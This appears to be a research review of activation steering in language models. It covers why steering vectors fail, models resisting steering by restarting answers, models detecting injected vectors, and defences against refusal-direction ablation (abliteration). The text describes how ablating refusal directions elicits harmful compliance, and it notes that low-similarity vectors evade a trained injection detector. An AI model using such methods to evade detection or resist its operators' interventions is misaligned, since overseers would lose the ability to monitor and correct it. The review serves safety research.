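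In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) looked for signs of unreliable steering in the training data from 36 similar datasets. Steering Llama-2-7b-Chat was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, so their mean represented each pair fairly well. It was also more reliable when activations for and against the behaviour separated clearly along the vector.

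Bas and Novak found no such relationship across their 50 behaviours, with a correlation of −0.045 between vector separation and average trait score. This may not conflict with Braun's results, because Bas and Novak used the size of the average difference, while Braun's measures also depend on how consistent that difference is. Two groups can be far apart on average but still overlap a lot. Bas and Novak also describe their measure in two ways, as a distance between activations and as a gap in trait scores between the texts used to make the vector.

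The type of behaviour mattered more. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 and prompting the same model scored 87.9. For stock characters such as pirates, steering scored 67.1 and prompting scored 88.7.

Using more training examples to make the vector sometimes helped. For a vegan persona, vectors made from small training sets worked best at low strengths, while those made from larger sets kept improving as the strength rose. If a vector made from more examples works where an earlier one failed, the failure was probably due to the earlier vector. But the average difference also shrank as the number of examples grew, so the higher strengths may partly have made up for a shorter vector.

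### Why a readable concept may not be steerable

Researchers often choose a steering direction because a probe can detect the behaviour from it. But a probe can work from a correlation alone, so steering along that direction may fail to change the behaviour even if the model does not resist.

Let B(h) be how strongly the model will show the behaviour, given the activation h. For a small push,

B(h + αv) ≈ B(h) + α(g · v)

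where g is the gradient, the direction in which B rises fastest. A probe does well if v separates the two classes of examples. Nothing in its training requires g · v to be large.

For example, suppose activations have two components, and only the first affects how cheerful later layers make the answer. Cheerful texts average (2, 6) and gloomy ones (−2, −6). If both components are equally noisy, the second distinguishes the two kinds of text much better, but adding to it doesn't make the answer more cheerful. The CAA vector, (4, 12), does increase the first component, but most of its length is in the second, where it may disturb anything else that depends on that component.

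*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports that in Gemma-2-2B, a simple trained classifier could identify a concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. A better predictor of whether steering would work was linear accessibility, the share of prompts for which the model's own output matrix, applied at an earlier layer, already gives the right token.

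The main test used 24 families of two-answer questions, each with balanced groups and matching templates. For each family, it compared the highest accessibility at any layer with the largest rise in the target token's probability under steering. The rank correlation between the two measures was between 0.86 and 0.91 in all five models.

Some of this agreement arises because concepts that can't be decoded at all with the output matrix also barely respond to steering. Among families with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Every answer was also a single token. A vector that favours the token "Paris" near the end of the network produces the answer almost directly, but no single token corresponds to honesty.

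One measurement is evidence against damping, another possible reason that early steering failed. Across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, steering tended to work best where small random pushes changed the output least per unit of push length. Early pushes can therefore reach the output without making the intended token more likely. However, the layers aren't fully comparable, because activations are usually shorter in early layers, so a push of the same length changes them proportionally more.

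Gender is an exception worth testing for resistance. The output matrix could read it fairly well, with an accessibility of 0.50, and the steering direction correctly favoured "she". Yet steering raised that token's probability by only 0.012. The paper attributes the small increase to a starting probability of about 0.4, which it says left little room for improvement, but the probability could still have risen by about 0.6.

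### Behaviours carried by several directions

Ablation can also fail without any resistance. Suppose three perpendicular directions each contribute 2 to refusal, and the model refuses when the total exceeds 3. Removing one direction leaves 4, so the model still refuses. Measuring the other two contributions before and after the ablation would distinguish this from self-repair. They would stay at 2 if the behaviour was only spread out, and grow if other components had compensated.

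If the threshold were 5 instead, removing any one of the three directions would stop the refusal. Three researchers could then each find a different direction and conclude that it alone controls refusal.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues tested how many directions are needed to steer refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026). They used three statistical methods to extract sets of one, two, three and five directions from 200 contrasting pairs. They added these directions to make the models refuse harmless requests, and ablated them to stop refusals.

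For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough for both purposes, and more directions added little. All three methods found a working direction in Qwen, but in Llama only principal component analysis failed to find one. This method subtracts the average difference between the pairs, which CAA uses as its steering vector, before computing directions.

The models also refused when instructed to refuse every request, and these refusals were much harder to remove. Llama still refused after five directions were ablated, while Qwen's answers became less coherent. Wang and colleagues conclude that this kind of refusal has a richer structure than five directions can capture.

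There are at least two other possible explanations. The researchers took these directions from the last token of completed responses, so the directions may describe a refusal that the model has already written and have little to do with the decision to refuse. The other explanation, and the only one that involves resistance, is that later layers attended to the instruction again and restored the refusal. This was possible because the instruction stayed in the prompt and the ablation covered only the middle third of the layers.

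### Five tests

The scheme proposed below is based on the mechanisms described so far and is not an established protocol. It covers added vectors and gives the outcome expected under each explanation.

| Test | The vector never controlled the behaviour | Damping or counterweights | Recovery during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the strength in steps | No effect on the behaviour before the text breaks down | Effect weaker than expected, but clear at higher strengths | Recovery most common at intermediate strengths |
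| Add random directions of equal length | Same effect on the behaviour as the vector | Vector has a larger effect at some strengths | Vector has a larger effect early in the answer |
| Compare later layers with and without the vector | Difference may persist without the intended effect | Difference shrinks, or other components oppose it | Difference may persist, since the vector is still on |
| Score each part of the answer | No effect from the start | Weak effect throughout | Strong effect that later fades |
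| Supply the steered text with steering off | Nothing to correct | Little to correct | Recovery also occurs if the text is enough to cause it |

The dose-response curve alone can't distinguish resistance from a faulty vector. An activation plateau should produce a threshold in the curve. A counterweight should only make the curve less steep, but so would a noisy vector with a small useful component.

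The random directions used for comparison should be differences between the model's activations on unrelated real texts, because layers may respond differently to directions made from random numbers. If the steering vector changes the intended behaviour no more than the comparison directions do, there is no effect for the model to resist.

At later layers, researchers need to measure the whole difference between the steered and unsteered activations, not just the part along the injected vector. If a component seems to oppose the steering, they can fix its output at the unsteered value while still applying the vector. If the component had reduced a shift of 5 to 2, this should restore the shift to 5. This comes closest to testing whether the steering would work without that opposition. If the behaviour still doesn't appear, either the vector doesn't work or something else opposes it.

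Scoring the steering effect at each position in an answer is the quickest way to recognise recovery. If the effect is strong in the first paragraph and gone by the third, the vector must have worked at first. This method needs longer answers than most multiple-choice tests provide.

The prefilling test helps identify what causes recovery, and it showed that Llama-3.3-70B can restart an answer without the vector. But the vector clearly worked at first, since it pulled answers far off topic. An ineffective vector is therefore a poor explanation for ESR, though it may explain many other steering failures.

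### A published failure

Liu tried to correct "overthinking" by Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions. Liu uses this term for cases where the model answers a question correctly in at least six of ten attempts but gets it wrong in another long chain of reasoning.

A linear probe could partly distinguish overthinking from other mistakes. It was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. The paper's abstract calls the 71.6% balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, but the body reports a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. A separate probe distinguished overthinking from correct reasoning with 81.5% accuracy.

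Steering did not reliably turn this information into better answers. Liu tested 29 configurations, most of them on all 1,273 questions. The main vectors for specific types of mistake lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and a vector for mistakes in general lowered it by 12.1.

Liu suggests that the direction for overthinking overlaps with the computation the model needs to answer at all. About 88% of the overthinking vector, by squared length, lay along a direction shared by three types of mistake, compared with 0.1% of a refusal vector. Part of this gap arises because Liu averaged only the three mistake vectors to get the shared direction, leaving out refusal. With refusal included, the figures were about 67% and 15%.

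Liu cites the research on ESR but doesn't test for resistance. The diagnosis that follows is an inference from the published numbers, not Liu's conclusion.

The dose-response results suggest that the vector was ineffective rather than resisted. Liu used strengths from 0.5 to 3, and none produced a reliable gain. A vector from the stronger probe raised accuracy by 1.5 points at strength 1.5, which could easily be chance, and lowered it by 3.8 points at strength 3. There was no sign of a threshold above which the vector started to help.

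Liu compared ablating the overthinking direction with ablating ten random directions on the same 300 questions. Ablating the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while ablating the random ones raised it by 0.3 on average. The model's accuracy therefore depends on the overthinking direction or on something that overlaps with it. But the controls are incomplete, because they don't show how steering compares with adding a random vector of equal length.

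Liu also used refusal steering to check that the method worked, and it raised refusals from 4 to 9 out of 50. But this check used layers 26 to 28 and strengths from 2 to 6, while most of the medical tests used layers near the middle of the model and lower strengths. The check shows that the code worked, but the model could still have damped a vector injected at layer 16.

With Liu's main mistake-specific vectors at strength 1.5, about 142 wrong answers became right and 144 right answers became wrong. These changes suggest that the perturbation reached the output, though Liu did not follow it through later layers. However, rerunning a model with unstable answers would produce roughly the same result, and baseline accuracy varied from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs. Without reruns of the unsteered model, we can't tell how many answers would have changed anyway.

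Liu couldn't score recovery by position because the answers were multiple-choice, but did steer only part of the reasoning in one test. Steering the first half lowered accuracy by 11 points, and steering the whole answer lowered it by 7. If the model had recovered once the steering stopped, steering only the first half should have lowered accuracy less than steering the whole answer. Liu didn't give the steered reasoning to an unsteered model, so the early text may have kept accuracy low after the steering stopped.

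There is also some evidence that the model does not resist all changes at layer 16. Liu trained a small non-linear network to adjust the activations there, using a push Liu describes as similar in size to the linear one, and accuracy rose by 2.8 points. The gain is modest and comes from one comparison, but accuracy shouldn't have risen at all if the model cancelled every change at this layer.

Most likely, the linear vectors never controlled whether the answer was correct. The right answer differs from question to question, so adding the same vector each time might make a model more cautious, but it can't direct the model to the correct diagnosis. Damping is still possible. To test for it, Liu could add random vectors of the same length at layer 16, rerun the unsteered model, and compare the activations near the output. If the overthinking vector still had a large effect on those activations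 while accuracy did not change, damping would be a poor explanation.

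## Does a model that notices steering resist it better?

In the main test of whether a model can discount changes it detects in its activations, models became easier to steer after researchers trained them to detect injected vectors. The training also damaged the models in other ways, so the result doesn't show whether detection itself helps a model resist steering, makes it easier to steer or has no effect.

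### What untrained models report

Off-topic text alone can cause restarts, so a better test of steering awareness is to ask a model about the injection and count only what it says before its own text could reveal the injection. Lindsey (2026) ran such a test on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

Lindsey made vectors for 50 random words by recording the activations for prompts like "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average activations for other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent and reported the injection before naming the concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

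In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model wrote "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed", so the vector influenced the answer even though the model denied detecting it. In another, after an injection of "amphitheaters" at a later layer, the model also began with a denial, but then wrote the word out of place, broke off with "wait, that's odd" and reported an injection. This resembles ESR, and the model may only have reacted to its own text. Lindsey's criteria exclude such cases.

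Detection also depended on whether the prompt explained the injection. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injection. In ordinary use, a steered model gets no such explanation, so it may rarely report the steering.

An injection can even make a model less likely to disown its output. Lindsey inserted the unrelated word "bread" as Opus 4.1's answer, and the model afterwards called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected a "bread" vector before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. Something similar may explain why Llama-3.3-70B recovered less often from off-topic text while steering was on, since the vector would make the text fit the model's internal state. This is speculative because the models and tasks differ.

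### What the reports track

A model may also say "yes" when asked about an injected thought because the injection makes it more likely to say "yes" to questions in general. Lindsey found no such effect in Opus 4.1, but *Detecting the Disturbance* reports it in Llama-3.1-8B. At the first layer and the highest strength, injections raised the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on a question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. But the same model could identify, with up to 88% accuracy, which of ten sentences had received an injection. Guessing would give 10%, and a general bias towards "yes" can't explain the difference.

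In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the prewritten first exchange of a conversation. They switched the steering off before asking the model whether it had been steered, so it had to rely on stored activations. By default, steering hardly changed the probability of a "yes". When the prompt included a document explaining how a transformer can draw on its earlier internal states, the probability rose to 39.9% with steering, compared with 0.8% without it.

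The model's final answer understated how strongly its earlier layers indicated "yes". When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the output matrix to those layers, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three.

The table also includes results for Gemma 3 27B from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the Claude figure counts only answers that also name the right concept, and the Qwen figures are probabilities of "yes", not shares of written answers.

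| Model | Condition | Reports with an injection | Reports without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Best layer and strength | about 20% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | No document | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Document on introspection | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Unmodified, strength 2 | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Refusal direction ablated, strength 2 | 63.8% | 7.3% |

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested Llama-3.3-70B, the model with the highest ESR rate. Without a document, it distinguished injected from normal trials with 75.2% balanced accuracy, but the document that helped Qwen lowered this to 37.9%, below chance. Llama therefore has some sensitivity to injections, but this test doesn't show that the sensitivity is connected to its restarts.

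In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether such reports are about injections at all. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, without any change to its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often called these trials injections too. When Singh and colleagues added a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". They conclude that the models may only be sensitive to something unusual.

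This objection weakens claims about introspection more than the idea that detection could help a model resist. A general signal that something is wrong might be enough to make a model check its answer. But to undo the change within a forward pass, the model would also need to represent which concept the steering added and how strongly.

### From an injection to a report

Macar and colleagues traced detection in Gemma 3 27B with transcoders, small networks that imitate a feed-forward block using more interpretable features. They found a large set of features that become more active as the injection gets stronger, many of them specific to certain concepts. These "evidence carriers" suppress a smaller set of "gates", which normally promote the answer "No". When the researchers reset the gates to their unsteered values but left the injection in place, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

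Models seem to gain the ability to detect injections from training that comes after they have learned to predict text. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Across the published checkpoints from each training stage of OLMo-3.1-32B, false reports dropped to almost zero only after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The effect of ablating the refusal direction suggests that training also teaches models to deny having internal states, which hides some of their ability to detect injections.

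In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar division of labour among attention heads in smaller Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. They injected a vector at one of ten labelled tokens and asked the model for that token's label, or "none" if there was no injection. The models chose the right label in 44% to 66% of trials, averaged over six sets of labels, well above the 10% expected from guessing. However, the researchers had selected concepts that the models located well in earlier trials. The models also chose a label instead of "none" in 11% to 37% of trials without an injection.

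In each model, one or two "router heads" helped select the position, and a set of 32 "gate heads" influenced whether the model named a position at all. Resetting the gate heads to the values they had without the injection suppressed the report, even when the router heads still carried the position.

These components control what a model reports about an injection, and they can do so without writing anything against the injected vector.

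### Training models to detect injections

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report injections and name the injected concept. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called the adapter. In half of the detection examples, they injected one of 500 concept vectors about two-thirds of the way through the model. The other half had a misleading prompt, random noise or no injection. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary instructions to preserve the models' other abilities.

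They expected this to work because, under simplifying assumptions, an ideal detector needs only a linear readout of the residual stream. How well it can perform depends on a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Here α and v are again the steering strength and vector, and Σ is the covariance matrix of normal activations, which describes how much they vary in each direction. If activations vary along v independently of how they vary in perpendicular directions, the formula reduces to α times the length of v, divided by the standard deviation along v.

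Suppose v has a length of 6 and normal activations have a standard deviation of 3 along its direction. The SNR is then 1 at strength 0.5, 2 at strength 1 and 4 at strength 2. A detector that flags anything more than two standard deviations above the normal mean gives a false alarm about 2% of the time. It catches 16% of injections at strength 0.5, 50% at strength 1 and 98% at strength 2. A vector of the same length would be harder to detect in a direction where normal activations vary more.

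After training, Gemma 2 9B's detection rate rose steeply with injection strength in this way, from 0% at strength 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. The match is loose, though, because a single ideal detector with the last two rates would also catch almost 30% of injections at strength 0.5 and give false alarms on about 10% of clean prompts, and the model did neither.

On 121 concepts that were absent from training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections and named the right concept in 71.2%. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. None of the seven models gave a false alarm on clean prompts in the main evaluation. With 125 such trials, the true false-alarm rate could be 2% or 3%, and Gemma had a rate of 4% to 6% in a separate test with injections at different token positions.

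### Which directions the detector misses

Detection carried over to other kinds of vectors only if they pointed in roughly the same direction as the CAA vectors used in training. Fonseca Rivera and Africa made vectors for the same concepts in other ways and scaled them to the same length. Five methods produced vectors with a cosine similarity to CAA of about 0.7 or more, and Gemma detected 64% to 96% of these. Three others produced vectors with similarities below 0.3, and Gemma detected only 1% to 9%. It detected no random directions. An operator could therefore usually avoid this detector by using one of the three low-similarity methods.

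Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the model learned to recognise particular directions, not to detect anomalies in general. That is plausible, but the training partly guaranteed it. The negative examples included random vectors, so the model learned to answer that it detected nothing even when noise had altered its activations.

One experiment on how detection works injected a vector at layer 28 of Gemma and, at every later layer, compared the residual stream with and without the injection. The average difference at the last layer, layer 41, was defined as the detection direction. For 18 new concepts, the cosine similarity between the difference and this direction rose steadily from about 0.2 at layer 28 (an angle of about 78 degrees) to about 0.75 (about 41 degrees). Vectors that started out quite different therefore became much more alike.

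They also fitted one formula to predict the final difference from the injected vector:

predicted difference = Av + b

A is a matrix that can rotate and stretch v, and b is a fixed shift. On new concepts, the prediction had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the real difference. Stretching v without rotating it achieved only 0.44. Adding the predicted difference directly at layer 41 gave a report probability of 0.503, almost the same as with normal steering (0.502). Adding the original vector there gave 0.326, slightly below the 0.348 without injection.

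Some convergence near the output is unsurprising. By the last layer, the model is about to write "I detect" for many different concepts, so the differences should all contain whatever produces those words. The gradual rotation in earlier layers is more informative, as is the finding that no small group of attention heads was necessary. But rotation towards "I detect" does not necessarily reduce the vector's effect on an answer about something else.

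### Easier to steer after training

Fonseca Rivera and Africa then tested five of the models on 150 factual questions from the PopQA benchmark. They paired each correct answer with a plausible wrong one, made a vector for the wrong answer, and steered the model with it at six strengths from 4 to 32. The last two columns show how often the model gave the targeted wrong answer, averaged over the strengths.

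| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Wrong answer before training | Wrong answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

All five models became easier to steer, by between 4 and 25 percentage points, so at a minimum, being able to report an injection on request did not protect them. The test is weaker evidence about how a model behaves after detecting a particular injection, because the prompts asked factual questions rather than whether anything was unusual. Asking both kinds of question under the same injection, in separate runs, would show whether the models resisted better on the trials where they could detect it.

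The increase in steerability doesn't closely follow detection. *Steering Awareness* describes Gemma as having the strongest detection and links its large increase to that, but Qwen 2.5 32B detected more injections and its increase was about half as large. Qwen 2.5 7B detected nearly as many as Gemma and became only slightly easier to steer.

Incoherent answers explain part of the difference. At strength 32, 55% of the unmodified Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, and the test counts these as not steered. If, for example, 20% of all its answers had been the targeted wrong answer, that would be 44% of the coherent ones. The trained version stayed fluent, so more of its answers could count as steered. But the 55% applies to only one model at the highest strength, so it can't explain the whole pattern. Counting how often each model still gave the correct answer would measure resistance more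 fairly.

### Damage from the training itself

The fine-tuning also weakened refusals. Without steering, the unmodified Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, while the trained version complied with 23%. Steering towards compliance at strength 32 raised these rates to 19% and 55%.

The trained model was more susceptible to steering when measured in percentage points, but less susceptible when measured in odds. Steering raised its compliance by 32 percentage points, compared with 18 for the unmodified model. But it multiplied the odds of compliance by about 4 in the trained model and about 23 in the unmodified one. The estimate of 23 is very uncertain because the unmodified model's 1% compliance rate without steering comes from a single answer. The data clearly show that the trained model's refusals were weaker, but less clearly that it responded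 more strongly to the vector.

Gemma also lost other abilities. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%. Gemma had both the most severe damage and the largest rise in susceptibility, which fits the idea that general damage made the models easier to steer.

The training task may be another cause, though *Steering Awareness* does not test this. The correct response to an injection was a sentence naming its concept, so training rewarded Gemma and the other models for turning an injected vector into the matching word. Steering towards a wrong answer works in much the same way. The training also included fluent responses under injections at strengths up to 16, which may be why the trained models stayed coherent.

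### Separating awareness from damage

The missing control would be a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on the same prompts, injections and ordinary instructions for the same number of steps, but with the reports shuffled so that they no longer matched the injections. This training should damage the model about as much without teaching it to detect anything. Researchers could check that the damage was similar by comparing the two copies' maths scores and unsteered refusals, then run the PopQA test on both copies and the original model.

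The unmodified version of Gemma gave the targeted answer 14.1% of the time, and the detection-trained version gave it 39.6% of the time. If the sham version reached about 40%, detection would have made little difference. If it stayed near 14%, learning to detect or name injections would be the likely cause of the increase. If it reached 50%, detection would have provided about 10 points of protection that the damage had hidden. The published results are compatible with all three outcomes.

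Training another copy to report an injection without naming its concept would test whether naming the concept makes a model easier to steer. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) has already used a suitable task, in which models learn to identify which of ten sentences received an injection. In Llama-1B, average accuracy rose from 9.6% to 60.6%, while the MMLU score fell only from 49.1% to 46.7%. So detection training doesn't have to cause as much damage as it did in Gemma, although MMLU doesn't measure refusals.

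Researchers may also be able to vary awareness without fine-tuning the model's weights. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues raised detection in Qwen using only a document, so researchers could run the PopQA test with that document and with an irrelevant one of the same length. Macar and colleagues achieved a larger gain in Gemma 3 27B by training a single vector and adding it to one layer's output, which raised detection of new concepts by about 75 points without adding false alarms. Researchers could switch this vector on and off without changing the weights, though it could have side effects.

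The PopQA test doesn't cover ESR, because factual questions with short answers leave a model little room to restart. McKenzie and colleagues divide ESR into a "detection event" and sustained resistance, but that event is an explicit restart, which a model could make without being aware of the steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained Llama-3.3-70B to detect injections, and it then detected 86.9% of them, but it was not among the five models in the PopQA test. Measuring Llama-3.3-70B's ESR rate before and after detection training, with a sham-trained copy for comparison, would show whether awareness helps on tasks where recovery is known to happen.

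## Can prompts or training make a model harder to steer?

A single sentence in the prompt makes Llama-3.3-70B restart its answer about four times as often under steering, but the restarts are no more likely to succeed. Some kinds of training make refusals much harder to remove from a model, but this training mostly protects that one behaviour, so neither method makes a model resistant to steering in general.

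### An instruction to get back on track

McKenzie and colleagues repeated their steering experiment but added an instruction to each question telling the model to "stop and force yourself to get back on track" if it noticed itself going off topic. Llama-3.3-70B's multi-attempt rate rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and its ESR rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. The effect was weaker in the smaller models.

In both conditions, first attempts scored about the same and about half of the restarts improved the answer (51% without the instruction, 47% with it). So the instruction made the model start again more often, but didn't keep it on topic or make its second attempts better.

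This could happen without any monitoring. The instruction describes the behaviour that the judge counts, so it may just make phrases like "Wait, that's not right" more likely. Theron's maths experiment showed that a written cue can make a model backtrack almost regardless of whether there is anything to correct.

If the instruction improved monitoring, the extra restarts should follow bad first attempts, not good ones. Comparing restart rates for good and bad first attempts would test this, as would giving the model the instruction without steering. McKenzie and colleagues report neither test, and they don't claim that the prompt activates a monitoring circuit.

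The extra restarts still helped somewhat. Per 100 answers, about 24 more restarts produced 11 more recoveries, though some of these may have come simply from trying again.

McKenzie and colleagues also tried five other instructions, from "Don't get distracted!" to a statement that an SAE latent with a given label was steering the model. All of them helped Llama-3.3-70B, but the general instruction to stop and return to the topic helped most. This is a little surprising, because the label gives the model the information that steering awareness would provide. But the researchers picked the best instruction by how much scores rose between the first and last attempts, which favours restarts. A model that used the label to stay on topic from the start would have shown no such rise.

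### Training on written corrections

McKenzie and colleagues also tried to teach self-correction to Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely restarts on its own. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write answers that went off topic, admitted the mistake and then answered properly. In one, an explanation of how to add fractions turned into a passage on Roman aqueducts before the correction. They mixed these answers with ordinary ones in nine proportions, from 10% to 90% corrections, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each mixture.

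Training on the whole text would also have taught the model to write about aqueducts, so the researchers masked the off-topic part. The model still read that part as context, but only the tokens from the correction phrase onwards counted towards the training loss.

The more corrections the training data contained, the more often the model restarted under steering. The model had learned when to write an apology, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same, even though the training data covered the same 38 questions as the main experiment.

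One likely reason is that the researchers never switched steering on during training. The model practised returning to the question after reading off-topic text with normal activations, but in the test it had to do so while the vector changed its activations at every new token. McKenzie and colleagues suggest training under active steering as the next step. The vector's strength might also limit success, however much the model trains.

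The experiment couldn't show whether training made the model harder to push off topic in the first place. McKenzie and colleagues recalibrated the steering strength for every trained copy so that first attempts were equally poor, which would hide any such gain.

### Training while the activations are disturbed

Several methods change the activations during training, and their effect depends heavily on what they reward. *Steering Awareness* trained models with injected vectors but rewarded them for reporting the vectors, and the models became easier to steer. Adversarial training instead rewards models for answering correctly despite the changed activations.

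Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, alternated two steps for each harmful request:

1. Find a perturbation δ, no longer than a set limit, that minimises Loss(harmful answer | h + δ).

2. Adjust the weights to minimise Loss(refusal | h + δ).

The loss is low when the model gives the answer in brackets a high probability. The first step therefore searches for the most damaging perturbation within the limit, and the second trains the model to refuse despite it. The training perturbed four layers, only at the prompt tokens, and used ordinary conversations to preserve the model's other abilities.

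An attack that supplies the opening words of a compliant answer succeeded 48.8% of the time on Llama-3-8B before training. Ordinary refusal training reduced this to 13.5%, and training with perturbations in later layers reduced it to 6.8%. The second method also perturbed the input embeddings, so the later-layer perturbations may not account for all of the improvement. It took about nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training and lowered the MMLU score from 63.8% to 61.3%. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tries to reduce the computation by searching for perturbations in a smaller version of the model that keeps only the most important neurons.

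An alternative that takes less compute is to skip the search and add random perturbations, as *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) does in selected layers. Random perturbations may be poor training for resisting steering vectors, since models already seem to damp random directions more than meaningful ones.

Even training against perturbations found by search doesn't prepare a model for every intervention. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) ablated the refusal direction, the mean difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests, in the Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained. The model then gave harmful answers 45.0% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the original model.

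Yu and colleagues therefore trained models under that specific ablation. Their method, ReFAT, removes the refusal direction on a random share *p* of the harmful requests:

Loss = p · Loss(refusal | direction removed) + (1 − p) · Loss(refusal | normal activations) + Loss(helpful answer | harmless request)

The direction can move as the weights change, so they re-estimated it every four training steps. This needs no search, so it added only about half a forward pass to each training step.

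After training, ablating the direction produced harmful answers 10.4% of the time in Llama-3-8B. The rate fell from 85.6% to 21.1% in Mistral-7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% in Gemma-7B. No model's MMLU score fell by more than one point. Mistral complied with slightly fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous (88.4%, down from 92.4%), but ordinary refusal training caused the same drop.

The ablation still affected the trained Llama's first words. The model tended to open in a chatty, cooperative tone, for example with "The not-so-simple question!", and then refuse. The training seems to have taught the model another way to refuse, without stopping the ablation from changing its activations.

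### Spreading or hiding the refusal direction

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can edit them to remove the refusal direction permanently, which is known as abliteration. Recent defences try to make abliteration fail by spreading refusal over more of the model's activity or by making the refusal direction hard to find.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) fine-tunes models on extended refusals, which spread the refusal over more tokens. Refusal rates stayed above 90% after abliteration, while the original models' rates fell by 70 to 80 percentage points. The training lowered MMLU scores by only 0.5–1.3%. However, none of the defended models remained fully coherent once abliterated, which affects attackers more than ordinary users and suggests that refusal had become entangled with other abilities.

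The wording of the refusals used in training may alone affect how vulnerable a model is to steering. In a case study of OLMo-2 1B, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) links this vulnerability to refusals that all begin in much the same way. Such repetition concentrates the training updates in a few directions. Varying the openings can spread the updates over more directions, so that removing one has less effect.

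Other defences hide the refusal signal without retraining the model. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) edits the weights so that refusal appears in the residual stream along random substitute directions, then adjusts the components that read it. This raised the refusal score after abliteration by 2.16 points in Llama-3-8B and 14.70 points in Gemma-2-9B, but Gemma lost more ability. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) plants a false signal for the attacker to remove, then makes a second edit to restore answers to harmless requests.

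Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, train the model so that harmful and harmless requests look alike along the direction an attacker would estimate. They measure how far apart the two groups are with

separability = (difference in means)² / (sum of variances)

Suppose activations along the direction average 6 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, with a variance of 4 in each group. The separability is 36/8 = 4.5. Halving every activation leaves it at 9/2 = 4.5, so the model can't lower the separability just by shrinking its activations. If the difference in means falls to 1 at the original variance, the separability is only 0.125, and the attacker's estimate is mostly noise. Other terms in the loss preserve the model's original refusals and helpful answers, and train it to refuse even after a compliant opening.

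Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Harm, scored from 0 to 1, measures how far the model complied with forbidden requests. The overall score combines low harm across five attacks with answer quality, willingness to answer harmless requests and MMLU performance.

| Defence | Harm after removing the direction | Harm after an automated search for the best edit | Coherent answers | Overall score |
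|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 99% | 0.47 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.61 | 0.86 | 87% | 0.52 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 99% | 0.29 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.04 | 0.05 | 54% | 0.42 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 100% | 0.86 |

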